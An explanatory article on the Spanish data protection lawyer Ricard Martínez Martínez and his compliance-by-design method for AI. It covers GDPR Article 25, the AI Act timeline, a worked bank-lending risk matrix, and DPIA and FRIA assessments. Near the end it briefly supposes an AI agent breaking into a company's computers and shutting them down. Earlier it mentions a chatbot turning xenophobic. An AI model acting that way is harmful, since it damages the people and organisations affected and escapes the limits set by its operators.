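# Ricard Martínez Martínez on privacy by design and risk assessment in AI development

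## Ricard Martínez, the Valencia chair and the legal background

Ricard Martínez Martínez is a Spanish constitutional lawyer who teaches at the Universitat de València and specialises in data protection, the law on what organisations may do with information about people. Much of his recent work concerns privacy by design in the development of artificial intelligence. Privacy by design means that engineers build safeguards for people's information into a system during design, rather than adding them after release. The European Union made this a legal duty in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Martínez argues, in a 2019 article and in later writings, that AI developers should take the same approach to the other laws that affect their product, from the first day of a project.

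### Career

Martínez Martínez worked on data protection as an administrator before he taught it. According to his curriculum vitae, he joined the university's technical staff in 2002 to check its databases against data protection law, and he received his doctorate in constitutional law there in January 2004. His research field throughout his career has been the right to data protection. In 2004 he published *Una aproximación crítica a la autodeterminación informativa*, a 403-page critical study of "informational self-determination", the doctrine that people should control what others do with information about them.

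From May 2007 to June 2011, Martínez ran the studies area of the Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD), which enforces the country's data protection law. He oversaw its guides for organisations and directed the development of Evalúa, a program for checking compliance with the Spanish data protection act then in force. He was then president of the Asociación Profesional Española de Privacidad (APEP), an association of data protection professionals, until May 2016. Under him it created a certificate for data protection officers, who advise organisations on data protection law and monitor their compliance. It also campaigned against "zero-cost" compliance offers, which it saw as a threat to the profession. Martínez has been data protection officer for four Spanish universities. When he asks AI developers to bring such specialists into their teams, he is advocating for his own profession, but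 he also has long experience of its work.

His best-known public commission came from the Spanish government, which wanted a Charter of Digital Rights to guide later legislation. His official biography, the Universitat de València's *Director of the Chair*, lists him as one of the five rapporteurs of the expert group that drafted it. The government presented the Charter in July 2021, but it is not binding in itself.

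### The Microsoft chair

Martínez has directed the Universitat de València's Chair for Privacy and Digital Transformation, which Microsoft sponsors, since 12 December 2016. A company chair is a long-term agreement between the university and a firm for teaching, research and public outreach, and its director need not be a professor. The university presented the chair publicly in February 2017. According to the page *Chair for Privacy and Digital Transformation Microsoft-UV*, the chair aims to show that privacy can drive a digital transformation that respects fundamental rights, and to persuade public bodies and companies of this.

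In a leaflet from the Universitat de València, Gabriel López, then Microsoft's director of regulatory affairs for Spain and Portugal, said the company sponsored the chair because it wanted a place to reflect on the opportunities of digital change and to deal responsibly with its risks. The leaflet doesn't include the amount of funding or the contract terms, so readers can't tell from it whether Microsoft has any say over what the chair studies. The message that privacy and innovation support each other certainly suits a large software company, which is a reason to test Martínez's claims against evidence from elsewhere but not to dismiss them.

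Most of the chair's work consists of seminars and talks, mainly for students. In its first year, according to the Universitat de València's news pages, it held events on the coming GDPR, the security problems of Valencian public administrations and big data in health research. In 2021 it started a debate series called CafeterIA (IA is the Spanish abbreviation for AI), with sessions on prenatal medicine and on ethics in AI development. By January 2024 its meetings on "AI and Human Development" had reached their fourth edition, which the university announced as covering the economics of AI and the challenges of the EU's AI Act. Martínez was developing his own method during these years. In a March 2022 talk listed by the university, he argued that the new European rules on AI call for a compliance methodology, especially for assessing risk and providing legal support during design.

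Companies took part in some of this. Elene Grimme, a Microsoft associate general counsel, spoke at a 2022 conference on health research. The only collaboration with a clear product is HealthData 29, a guide to building a public repository of health data that researchers can share. The law firm Garrigues' *Foundation 29 receives the AEPD award for a project* credits the guide to the Spanish foundation Foundation 29, working with Microsoft, the chair and Garrigues itself. According to Iberian Lawyer's *Garrigues advises Microsoft on “Healh Data” guide launch*, Microsoft launched the guide, and the COVID-19 pandemic was one of the reasons for sharing hospital data faster.

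In January 2021 the AEPD gave the project a joint first prize for good practice in complying with the GDPR, shared with a set of icons for explaining data use to the public. Garrigues praised the guide's legal design as innovative and fully compliant, but the firm was judging its own work. The AEPD's prize carries more weight, even though Martínez had once run one of the agency's departments. However, the prize was for a guide and a repository, and it does not measure how many hospitals later shared data or how many developers changed the way they work.

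HealthData 29 also shows that Martínez is sympathetic to large data collections. Martínez Martínez (2020) asked the Spanish parliament's commission on pandemic recovery for a national plan for "data donors" and for common conditions under which researchers could use the public health system's records. He has since taken charge of the legal and ethical side of CHAIMELEON and EUCAIM, two European projects that collect cancer images for AI research, according to *Ricard Martínez Martínez*, a biography from the Brussels university VUB.

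The university's page on the chair still named him as director in January 2026. His 2021 curriculum vitae listed both the directorship and a research post at IRTIC, the university's institute for robotics and information technology, so recent papers that place him at IRTIC do not show that he has left the chair. IRTIC is among the affiliations in *How the First Medical Imaging Cancer Atlas EUCAIM Was Populated* (2025), which he co-wrote with Penadés Blasco, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues.

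### Personal data and the people who answer for them

Suppose a hospital holds chest scans of lung cancer patients. A software company wants to use them to train a model that marks tumours for the radiologist.

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A patient's name is personal data, and so are the record number, the examination date and the scan if someone could trace them back to the patient. Health information belongs to a special category under Article 9. Organisations may use it only on listed grounds, including the patient's explicit consent, medical care, and scientific research under a law that provides safeguards.

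The law places the main responsibility on the "controller", the person or body that decides why and how to use the data. The hospital is the controller when it treats patients. A cloud company that only stores the scans on the hospital's instructions is a "processor", with narrower duties. The software company's role depends on what it does. If it trains a model for its own product, it is using the data for its own purpose and becomes a controller too, alone or jointly with the hospital. Teams can easily miss this if they assume the hospital has already dealt with privacy.

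Article 5 sets out the principles that every controller must follow.

| Principle in Article 5 | What the controller must do | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | Have a legal ground and tell people how it uses their data | Find a ground for the research as well as for the treatment, and inform patients |
| Purpose limitation | Collect data for stated purposes and avoid incompatible ones | Scientific research with proper safeguards counts as compatible with treatment; passing scans to an insurer to set premiums would not |
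| Data minimisation | Use only what the purpose needs | Leave out home addresses if the model needs only the image and the diagnosis |
| Accuracy | Keep data correct and, where necessary, up to date | Correct a scan filed under the wrong diagnosis |
| Storage limitation | Keep identifiable data no longer than the purpose requires | Set a date for deleting the research copy; research may justify a longer period |
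| Integrity and confidentiality | Protect data against loss, leaks and misuse | Restrict access to the scans and log each use |
| Accountability | Be able to prove compliance with all of the above | Record each decision and the reasons for it |

Some of these principles are hard to apply to machine learning. Minimisation depends on the controller knowing which data it needs, but a development team often finds out which variables help only by trying them. Accuracy is difficult for a different reason, which is that a model's outputs are estimates. The AEPD addressed both principles in a technical note of July 2026. Santos (2026) explains in *La AEPD vincula la exactitud del RGPD a la finalidad del tratamiento* that, for the AEPD, accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing and does not require absolute truth. A roughly drawn tumour outline might then be accurate enough for counting cases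 but too inaccurate for training the company's model. Somebody therefore has to define the purpose before anyone can judge whether the data are accurate enough.

### Pseudonymised and anonymised data

Before sending out the scans, the hospital can replace each patient's name with a code and keep the list that links codes to patients secure. The scans are then pseudonymised, but they remain personal data for the hospital because it can still link each code to a patient. Every principle in the table therefore continues to apply.

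The GDPR does not apply to anonymised data, so the threshold for anonymisation is high. Under Recital 26, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, data are anonymous only if no one could identify the patient by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the technology available. Deleting the name is seldom enough. Scanners write dates and identification numbers into the image file, and a rare tumour combined with an age and the name of a small hospital may identify a single person. The same test determines whether coded scans are personal data for the software company, which has never seen the hospital's list. They are if the company has a realistic way of working out who the patients are.

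Researchers are reluctant to give up pseudonymisation because it lets the hospital add results later. Two years after a scan, the hospital can still record with it whether the treatment worked, provided it has kept the list and not destroyed every link to the patient.

### The duty in Article 25

Martínez builds on Article 25, whose first paragraph covers data protection by design. The controller must put in place technical and organisational measures that give effect to the principles of Article 5, both when it decides how to process the data and during the processing. The article gives pseudonymisation as an example. The hospital must therefore decide on codes, access and deletion before the first scan leaves the archive.

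When choosing measures, the controller takes into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people's rights. So a small clinic with forty scans does not have to do what a national archive does. Where the risk is likely to be high, Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment, which is a fuller study.

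Under the second paragraph of Article 25, a system may by default process only the data needed for each specific purpose. This limit applies to how much data is collected, how extensively it is used, how long it is stored and who has access to it. If the hospital's research platform gives every researcher access to every patient's full record until an administrator restricts it, the platform has the wrong default, even if nobody ever looks at the records. A breach of Article 25 can bring a fine of up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

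Article 25 binds only controllers, which leaves an important gap for AI. A company that sells finished software and never handles the hospital's data has no duty under Article 25 for what the hospital later does with the product. Recital 78 only encourages producers to keep data protection in mind. The hospital has to find a product that lets it comply, after the developer has already made the important design choices. Martínez's demand that developers take on the task themselves therefore goes beyond the wording of the GDPR wherever the developer is not a controller.

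### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act of 2024 applies directly to developers. *RGPD vs AIR* (Gavara Feijóo and Piedrafita Abión, 2024), a comparison written during an internship at the Catalan Data Protection Authority, notes that the Act mainly sets conditions for bringing AI systems onto the EU market and gives individuals few new rights. The Act imposes duties on "providers", who develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name, and on "deployers", who use it in their work. In the example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, and some deployers of these must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

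Those duties do not yet apply. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), citing delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices.

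The parts in force in December 2026 are the bans on certain practices, a softened duty to support the AI literacy of staff, the rules for general-purpose models and the transparency duties. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable. A ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026. That date is also the deadline for generative systems already on the market before August to mark their output as artificial. The remaining transparency duties, such as those on deepfakes, kept their earlier date, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

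Tumour-marking software is usually a medical device that needs outside assessment before sale. If this software is one, the company has until August 2028 to meet the high-risk requirements. A version already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The GDPR, including Article 25, already applies to the hospital's plans for the scans.

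## Why he wants legal compliance built in from the start

Data protection law covers only part of what can go wrong with an AI system. A recruitment model may keep every applicant's CV safe and still rank women below men, which breaks equality law. In *Inteligencia artificial desde el diseño*, Martínez Martínez (2019) extends the idea behind Article 25 to all the law that applies to an AI project. He calls this *cumplimiento normativo desde el diseño*, or compliance by design. He argues that existing law already binds new technology, that new legislation arrives late, and that successful companies can pay for the harm they cause. Lawyers therefore have to join a project at its start.

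### The argument of the 2019 article

Martínez begins by rejecting an excuse he has often heard from the technology industry, that legal systems date from an analogue world and so don't apply to the digital one. The industry adds that technology can't wait for legislators to catch up. He argues that the legal system sets aims and principles for all human relations, whatever tools people use. An employer who turns down an applicant for being a woman breaks the law whether the decision came from a manager or a model. The English translation, *Designing artificial intelligence* (2019), obscures the point by translating the Spanish *analógico* as "analogous" rather than "analogue", by which he means from before the digital age.

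New legislation comes later, and Martínez complains that European lawmakers try to codify everything one technology at a time, first computing, then the internet, then social networks, then connected devices. Careful lawmaking takes time because it has to reconcile many interests, and the companies that call the process slow also delay it by lobbying. He accepts specific laws once a technology has been in use for a while, but not as the only strategy. The AI Act supports his point about timing. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and its postponed duties for high-risk systems will start to apply eight and a half years after his article.

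Martínez thinks the history of the internet shows why it fails to let companies build freely and then make them pay for any damage. He sees Mark Zuckerberg's early motto at Facebook, "Move fast and break things", as a general rule of business: if an idea can make money and engineers can build it, launch it first and do whatever it takes to win users. In legal terms, this means a company may do whatever no law expressly forbids. Companies that succeed this way grow so rich that they can treat fines and compensation as an operating cost.

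He cites only his own 2016 blog post for this last claim, written before the GDPR raised the maximum fine to 4% of worldwide turnover. Later figures are consistent with the claim. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion in May 2023, a year in which Meta made a profit of about $39 billion. However, the regulator also ordered Meta to stop sending European users' data to the United States, which is harder to budget for than a fine.

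Compensation is harder still with AI because it is often unclear who should pay. A customer-service chatbot may start giving xenophobic replies if it learns from hostile conversations, and then its designer, the company that uses it and the users can each blame the others. Some legal theorists would treat the machine itself as a responsible party, but Martínez fears that this would make it easy for everyone else to avoid responsibility.

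The team therefore has to apply existing law while it can still change the product. Martínez assigns this work to lawyers and ethicists inside the team, from what he calls *momento cero* (moment zero). He cites the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who observed that programmers set a program's rules when they write its code. A lawyer who arrives after the programmers have finished can do little except object. Martínez says lawyers must also learn how software teams build and test in repeated cycles, and get to know the facts instead of pontificating from a distance.

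If Martínez is right that some companies treat fines as a cost, those companies have little reason to hire a lawyer at moment zero and even less to take the advice, so the worst offenders won't adopt his method voluntarily. The method needs a check that can keep a product off the market, and in 2019 the EU had none for AI in general. The AI Act will require a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, although in many cases the provider will carry it out itself.

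### The photo-tagging example

Martínez Martínez illustrates the method in a footnote about social networks, which at first let any user tag another person in a photograph and now let people block such tags. He calls it completely false to attribute the change to newer data protection law, as many would. Article 18.1 of the Spanish Constitution already protected people's right to their own image, and a 1982 law gave them civil protection against its use without consent. He adds that international human rights norms and the courts of several countries protected it too.

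If the networks had followed his method, a lawyer would have identified the right to one's own image during planning. The engineers would then have treated the wishes of the person in the photo as a requirement, like loading speed or storage space. The blocking tool would have been in the beta, the trial version companies give to early users, instead of an update years later.

The example shows that the right at stake was older than the technology and easy to find, but it is less convincing as proof that the law dictated the design. The 1982 law is mainly about taking and publishing someone's picture, while a tag adds a name to a picture that a user has already published. The engineers could have asked the person before each tag appeared, let them remove it later, or switched tagging off by default, and the image right alone doesn't determine which. A network could also have argued that its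 users were responsible for the photos, because EU law has limited the liability of hosting services since 2000. Martínez also chose the example in hindsight, whereas a team starting a project has to work out which of many old rights its product will affect.

### Dignity, rights and trustworthy AI

Statutes differ between countries and sectors, so Martínez sets human dignity, protected through fundamental rights, as the standard above them all. He explains this with a story from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. A company secretly builds a general-purpose AI, earns a fortune with it, buys up the media and promotes politicians who favour peace and equality. The world becomes peaceful and sustainable. Martínez finds this disturbing despite the good results, because a few scientists and a machine have decided what is good for everyone. He compares it to enlightened despotism, in which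 eighteenth-century monarchs ruled for the people's benefit without giving them a say.

He also wants technology to advance rights as well as be limited by them. Article 18.4 of the Spanish Constitution requires the legislature to limit the use of computing to protect people's rights. Martínez interprets it today as a requirement to use computing properly, which can mean promoting it. He lists gains and losses for each right. For example, AI can assist medicine but also lead to discrimination on grounds of health, and some tools help people manage their privacy while profiling threatens it. A hospital that refuses to share any scans with researchers protects its patients' privacy but may hold back better diagnosis, and on this view both effects count. His article gives no rule for deciding between two rights that conflict. The closest it comes is the risk analysis he takes from data protection,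 in which a team estimates how likely and severe each harm would be.

His ethics are close to those of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, a few weeks before he submitted the article. A later Spanish AI bill, published by the Congreso de los Diputados, credits the guidelines with shaping the idea of trustworthy AI, which it describes as increasingly universal. In the guidelines, trustworthy AI has three components:

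- It is lawful, meaning that it complies with all applicable laws.
- It is ethical, which includes respect for human autonomy, fairness and the prevention of harm.
- It is robust, both technically and socially, because a well-meant system can still do damage.

The group wrote almost entirely about ethics and robustness and took legal compliance for granted. Martínez agrees with it about dignity and rights, but he works on compliance. He describes fundamental rights as a first legal barrier to the development of technology, and he wants developers to document their decisions so that others can examine them. People could then base their trust on records they can check and duties a court can enforce, rather than on a company's statement of values. Compliance contributes less to robustness. Martínez lists security as indispensable, but a lawfully built model can still miss tumours, and engineers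 have to test for that.

### His reply to the call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation headed by Tegmark, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Martínez (2023) replied in *Could We Stop Breaking Things With AI?* that none of the letter's concerns was new, and that the letter would have been unnecessary if companies and governments had ensured that existing rules were followed. He thought such urgency could only mean that laboratories were testing or launching products that violated democratic values and rights, in which case the first step was to obey the law.

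He also wanted new European and international law, modeled on the regulation of biomedical research. When genetic engineering alarmed people in the 1990s, European states agreed on the Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine. Ethics committees and controlled trials now govern what researchers may do to people. AI developed mostly outside this system. Martínez cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 32 machine learning models from industry in 2022 and three from universities. He says university researchers apply the lessons of medical ethics to their work, while industry regulates itself.

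Advocates of a pause have a good answer to the first part of this. Existing law works best on harms that a lawyer can describe in advance, but the letter was about systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". A risk analysis needs an estimate of likelihood, and nobody can give one for an ability that appears only after training. Martínez was also wrong to accuse the signatories of finding only one solution, to "press the panic button". The letter asked laboratories to spend the six-month pause agreeing on safety protocols, and it asked governments for AI regulators, auditing and liability rules, which is much of what he wanted himself.

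His medical comparison also supports the case for a pause. A drug company has to wait for permission before it tests a new medicine on people. In 1974 biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, and the following year they agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in California. Martínez is right that self-restraint cannot replace law, but biomedicine has used pauses to gain time to make rules. By late 2026 the debate had moved towards slowing AI development without stopping it.

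### Is existing law definite enough?

A designer needs to know both that a law applies and what it requires. Sometimes the requirement is easy to understand, as with a ban on rejecting job applicants because of their sex. It is much harder to say when a company may train a model on personal data. In November 2025, more than seven years after the GDPR began to apply, the European Commission proposed clarifying its rules for AI development, according to *Propuesta de Reglamento Digital Omnibus* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Pérez-Llorca.

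Spain's regulator, the AEPD, has found the law unclear. At an event hosted by the law firm ECIJA in May 2026, AEPD president Lorenzo Cotino called for "clear" rules on training AI with personal data, according to the firm's *The AEPD requests "clear" regulations on the use of personal data* (2026). At another meeting, he described the overlapping digital laws as a "regulatory patchwork", according to ECIJA's *The AEPD defines its roadmap in the face of the new risks*. When the agency issued its technical note on accuracy and minimisation in July 2026, Santos said that the question had received little attention until then.

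So a lawyer at the start of a project can name the relevant principle but often has to guess how a regulator will apply it. Martínez could reply that this makes early advice more valuable, since the team can still choose a design that would be lawful on several readings. That is fair, but the advice then takes more work and offers less certainty than in the photo-tagging example.

The GDPR's rule on explicit consent is clear, but in his reply to the pause letter Martínez called such consent "absolutely ineffective", because individuals always lose in such unequal dealings with large companies. By his account, a developer could follow the rule from the first day and still protect nobody. This ineffectiveness is a better reason for new legislation than the slowness of existing legislation.

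### Innovation and the regulators

Critics of European regulation say it holds innovation back. García Mexía (2025), for example, links Europe's regulatory model to its struggle to catch up with the United States and China in AI. This objection is to EU digital law as a whole, and early legal review within a project is a much smaller matter. Review takes time at the start, but it can save a team from rebuilding a finished product. Martínez Martínez gives no figures for either effect, so it isn't clear from his article which is larger. In his own account of the internet, the first company to reach the market tends to win it, so a careful company may lose to a careless one unless the law holds both to the same standard.

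The burden also depends on a company's size. In a January 2025 podcast from datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data portal, Martínez said he wasn't worried about large companies, which already have compliance units and advisers. He was more concerned about small ones. He teaches future AI entrepreneurs, and said that when they meet the legal framework, "the world comes crashing down on them" because they see no support they can afford. He warned that without public investment, only companies with plenty of capital would be able to comply. He spoke from experience and cited no survey, but this is a serious concession because he wants every AI project to have legal support throughout.

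In 2019 he had instead argued that Spain's data protection authorities had done more than the law itself to hold projects back, though he admitted that the law did not have a reputation for favouring innovation. He wrote that the authorities applied the rules with a regular and worrying ignorance of the actual circumstances. He was a former AEPD official, but he named no project that the agency had stopped, so readers can't check his claim. His later complaint about anonymisation rules in medical research is more specific.

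It is also hard to separate the law from the authorities in the way he does. The GDPR works largely through general principles, and a designer learns what "necessary" data means from the regulator's guidance and decisions. If those are too strict, part of the reason is that the law left so much for the regulator to decide. Martínez still doesn't want weaker supervision. In 2023 he accepted that Canada and Italy were right to investigate ChatGPT, but complained that the authorities had no common, predictable approach for the industry as a whole.

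### His view since the AI Act

Martínez's criticism of regulators has hardly changed. In the podcast he said he saw "a very dark future" if data protection and AI authorities imposed standards of excellence that companies and universities could not meet. He thought that with practical rules and public support, European companies could compete by offering safe, reliable products.

He has come to view laws on a single technology more favourably. In 2019 he criticised the EU for regulating each invention in turn, but in datos.gob.es's podcast he defended the AI Act, a law of that kind. He compared it to the rules for building cars, which manufacturers must meet before they can sell a car. He had always accepted specific laws in due course, so this isn't a reversal. He also traced the Act to the old legal maxim "do no harm", which fits his claim that the basic principles had always existed.

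In his newer writing, he assigns more of the work to the organisations that use AI. In a September 2025 article, he advised them to define their purpose, put their data in order and train their staff before adopting a system (datos.gob.es, 2025). He imagined a junior hospital doctor who doesn't want to keep waking a senior colleague and instead asks a chatbot for a diagnosis, a use nobody had intended for the tool in Spain. This could harm a patient even if the developer had done everything right.

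In the same article he compared the marketing of chatbots to that of the early social networks, with free access for everyone, which brings in data and gets people used to the product. He still expected the law to help, and thought the AI Act's duty to train staff was so important that he quoted it in full. The EU has since softened that duty.

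## The development cycle and the assessment of risk

Staff training is also the first phase of the development method that Martínez Martínez proposes for AI. He adapted it from a guide to software development with data protection by design, which Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, launched in 2017. Datatilsynet later acted as rapporteur for the EU guidelines on Article 25. The guide divides a project into training, requirements, design, coding, testing, release and maintenance. Martínez Martínez keeps these phases but applies them to all the law that affects an AI system.

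Martínez writes much more about the lawyer's work than about the developer's. For the technical side, Lauvset's presentation *Innebygd personvern og personvern som standard* (2019) and Lexgo's *Data protection by design & by default* (2019) are useful summaries of the guide.

### The seven phases

In this cycle, "training" means teaching the staff, not fitting the model to data. Martínez wants respect for rights to guide ordinary decisions across the organisation, without turning programmers into lawyers. If a bank were building a model to decide which applicants get a loan, its lawyer might explain what equality law means for lending, while the developers learn secure coding and the basics of data protection.

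The lawyer does most of the work on requirements, finding every law that could apply to the model, including consumer credit and equality law, and then analysing the risks. The developers describe whose data the model will use, where the data come from and who will receive them. They also turn people's rights into functions, such as a way for applicants to correct a wrong income figure.

During design, the developers look for a structure that uses little data, hides identities and keeps datasets separate. They then search the components and data flows for weak points, a process engineers call threat modelling. The lawyer checks the design against the principles of Article 5, and the team records its choices.

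Under the Norwegian guide, developers in the coding phase should use approved tools, ban unsafe functions and switch off unnecessary tracking. Martínez is more interested in how often programmers change their approach as they run into problems, see new possibilities and find unexpected patterns in the data. The bank's developers might discover that the hour when people apply helps to predict default. Nobody considered this variable in the requirements, so the lawyer has to assess it before it goes into the model. Martínez therefore asks for permanent legal support and argues that both the final product and every task in its development must be lawful.

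Developers then test whether the software meets its requirements and try to break its security. They review the threat model again, since finished software often differs from its specification. According to Lauvset, the team should then also return to its data protection impact assessment, which lets the lawyer review the system again now that it has been built. Before release, the data protection officer and a security adviser verify that the safeguards work, and the developers prepare an incident plan and archive their records. In Martínez's account, the lawyer must also make sure the product is lawful when it goes on sale.

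During maintenance, the developers fix faults and monitor security. The lawyer studies errors, incidents and results, and proposes improvements. Martínez calls the whole process a Deming cycle, the loop of planning, doing, checking and acting used in quality management. He thinks AI needs this repetition because data analysis is so sensitive to bias. For example, the bank will retrain its model on new loans, which went only to people the previous model accepted. A new bias can appear even though nobody has changed the code, and the team then has to go back to the requirements.

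The cycle fits ordinary software better than machine learning. It has no separate phase for collecting data or fitting the model, which determine much of a model's behaviour. A code review that finds insecure functions won't reveal that the bank's loan officers used to avoid certain districts. Martínez covers data quality under the design phase, through the principles of Article 5. An AI team would do better to examine its data in a separate phase.

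### The risk matrix

For the risk analysis, the team lists the project's weaknesses and the threats it faces. It then estimates how likely each one is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Martínez Martínez reproduces a grid from the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) in which the team multiplies the two estimates.

| Likelihood | Severity: irrelevant (1) | Low (2) | Serious (3) | Significantly serious (4) |
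|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Probable (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Very likely (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

The scores fall into four bands: low, medium, high and very high. The team adds safeguards until the risk is tolerable. The AEPD's *Guia Práctica de análisis de riesgos en los tratamientos de datos personales* (2018) calls the level of risk before safeguards "inherent risk" and the level afterwards "residual risk".

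Postcodes are a good test because Martínez worried about them himself. He imagined an insurer that combines data on climate, pollution and habits in every postcode where a customer has lived. The insurer could then price each person's risk separately instead of spreading it across all customers, which would favour people from better-off areas.

The bank's scores and the cut-offs used here are illustrative. A score of 1 to 2 is low, 3 to 6 medium, 8 to 9 high and 12 to 16 very high. The draft model uses the applicant's postcode and was trained on past decisions in which the bank lent little in districts with large ethnic minorities, so it refuses some people there who would have repaid. The team rates this harm as very likely (4) and serious (3), since a refusal can deprive a family of a home. Multiplying the two ratings gives a score of 12, which is very high.

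Deleting the postcode has a limited effect because other variables, such as the branch where a customer opened an account, can stand in for it. The team now rates the harm as probable (3), which gives a score of 9, still high. It therefore checks how often the model would have refused past borrowers who repaid in each district. Removing the variables behind the differences between districts lowers the likelihood to 2. Loan officers also review every refusal within days and can overturn it. Mistakes then do less lasting damage, so the severity also falls to 2 and the residual score is 4, or medium.

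All these numbers are judgements. If the loan officers simply confirm the model's refusals and the tests miss a proxy for the postcode, the real score is still 9.

### When the law requires a fuller assessment

Martínez thinks lawyers may demand zero risk only where the harm to people's rights would be unacceptable. For serious risks of this kind, the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which he describes as an "aggravated risk analysis". It uses the same reasoning about likelihood and severity as other risk analyses, but the law prescribes when to do it and what it must contain.

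Under Article 35, the controller must carry out a DPIA before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The article names three cases:

- extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on them
- large-scale use of special categories of data, such as health records, or of data on criminal convictions
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places.

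The bank's model belongs to the first case. National authorities publish lists of other cases, and the AEPD's 2018 guide advises organisations to check those lists before analysing their own circumstances. An organisation that decides it doesn't need a DPIA should record why.

A DPIA must at least describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights, and set out the measures that will address them. The assessment of necessity and proportionality makes a DPIA more than a stricter risk analysis. The AEPD's *Gestión del riesgo y evaluación de impacto en tratamientos de datos personales* (2021) divides this assessment into suitability, necessity and proportionality in the strict sense. The bank would first ask whether postcodes improve its predictions, then whether repayment histories would work as well, and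 then whether any remaining gain justifies the burden on applicants from poorer districts. The bank must also consult its data protection officer and, where appropriate, the people affected.

Martínez expects the team to use the DPIA to decide whether the product is unviable or how to change it so that it still gives useful results. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, Article 36 obliges the controller to consult the data protection authority before starting the processing, which the authority can prohibit. According to Regjeringen, the Norwegian government's website, the maximum fine for skipping a required DPIA or consultation is the same as for a breach of Article 25. However, the controller judges whether the remaining risk is high, so a bank that gives its own model a 4 has no duty to consult the authority.

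### How the DPIA differs from the FRIA and ALTAI

The AI Act adds the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). A third tool, the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), is a questionnaire that the European Commission's expert group published in July 2020.

| | DPIA | FRIA | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The controller | For high-risk AI: public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that assess credit or price life and health insurance | Nobody; developers and deployers can choose to use it |
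| When | Before processing likely to be high-risk, with a review if the risk changes | Before first use, with updates if the facts change | At any time, preferably during development |
| Which harms count | Harms to people's rights and freedoms from the use of personal data | Harms to any fundamental right of the people affected | Failures in seven areas, including safety, fairness, human oversight and effects on society and the environment |

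Simón Castellano (2025), in *L'avaluació d'impacte en els drets fonamentals de l'ús d'intel·ligència artificial*, traces how the FRIA requirement was narrowed during the negotiations. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to require a FRIA for every high-risk system, but the final Article 27 covers mainly the public sector. In a FRIA, the organisation must describe how and for how long it will use the system, who may be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if harm occurs. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results.

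Simón Castellano fears that compliance will be cosmetic. Article 27 requires an assessment for the first use, and in similar cases it lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. Deployers must update information that has changed, but he argues that a new context can produce entirely different risks and needs a proper review.

The bank would need a DPIA and, once the postponed duties apply, a FRIA, which can build on the DPIA. A company that sells the bank a finished model may have to do neither. But Article 9 of the AI Act requires such a developer, as the provider of a high-risk system, to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. This duty is the closest of these to Martínez's cycle, and the EU adopted it five years after his article.

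### Rare harms and unlawful ones

Multiplying likelihood by severity can give very different harms the same score. Suppose a leak of loan files could reveal the address of a woman hiding from a violent former partner. The team might rate this unlikely (1) but significantly serious (4). It might also expect the system to send applicants a pointless extra email, which is very likely (4) but irrelevant (1). Both score 4, although the leak clearly deserves more attention. The ratings are only ranks, so a harm rated 4 is not necessarily four times as bad as one rated 1. The grid also doesn't account for the number of people affected.

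Martínez's exception for unacceptable harm lets a lawyer insist on preventing the leak whatever its score. But he doesn't say which harms qualify or who decides. The AEPD's 2021 guide treats risks with a very high impact separately, and a team that uses Martínez's grid should do the same.

A residual score of 4 doesn't make the bank's model legal if it still discriminates against an ethnic group. Martínez writes that nobody may develop something illegal, and he puts the legal analysis before the risk analysis. But he also counts damage to regulatory compliance among the impacts that the team should score, so a team could conclude that a breach of the law is tolerable if it is unlikely.

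In a talk at a Spanish congress of data protection officers, Villegas (2022) distinguished the risk of harm to people from an organisation's risk of fines, losses or a bad reputation. The AEPD's 2021 guide treats compliance as a precondition for managing risk. Settling compliance first is safer, but a lawyer can't always do so. EU equality law allows a practice that disadvantages an ethnic group if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A bank's lawyer assessing a lending model therefore needs to know how large the disadvantage is and whether a fairer model would predict repayment equally well. The development team will often have these figures only after testing.

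### Mantelero's criticism of DPIAs

Some harms from AI involve little or no personal data. An AI agent could, for example, break into a company's computers and shut them down without using anyone's records. A DPIA concerns what a controller does with people's data, so it is poorly suited to finding such dangers. Compliance by design covers more, because breaking into computers is a crime whatever they contain, but someone would still have to think of the attack when the team draws up its requirements.

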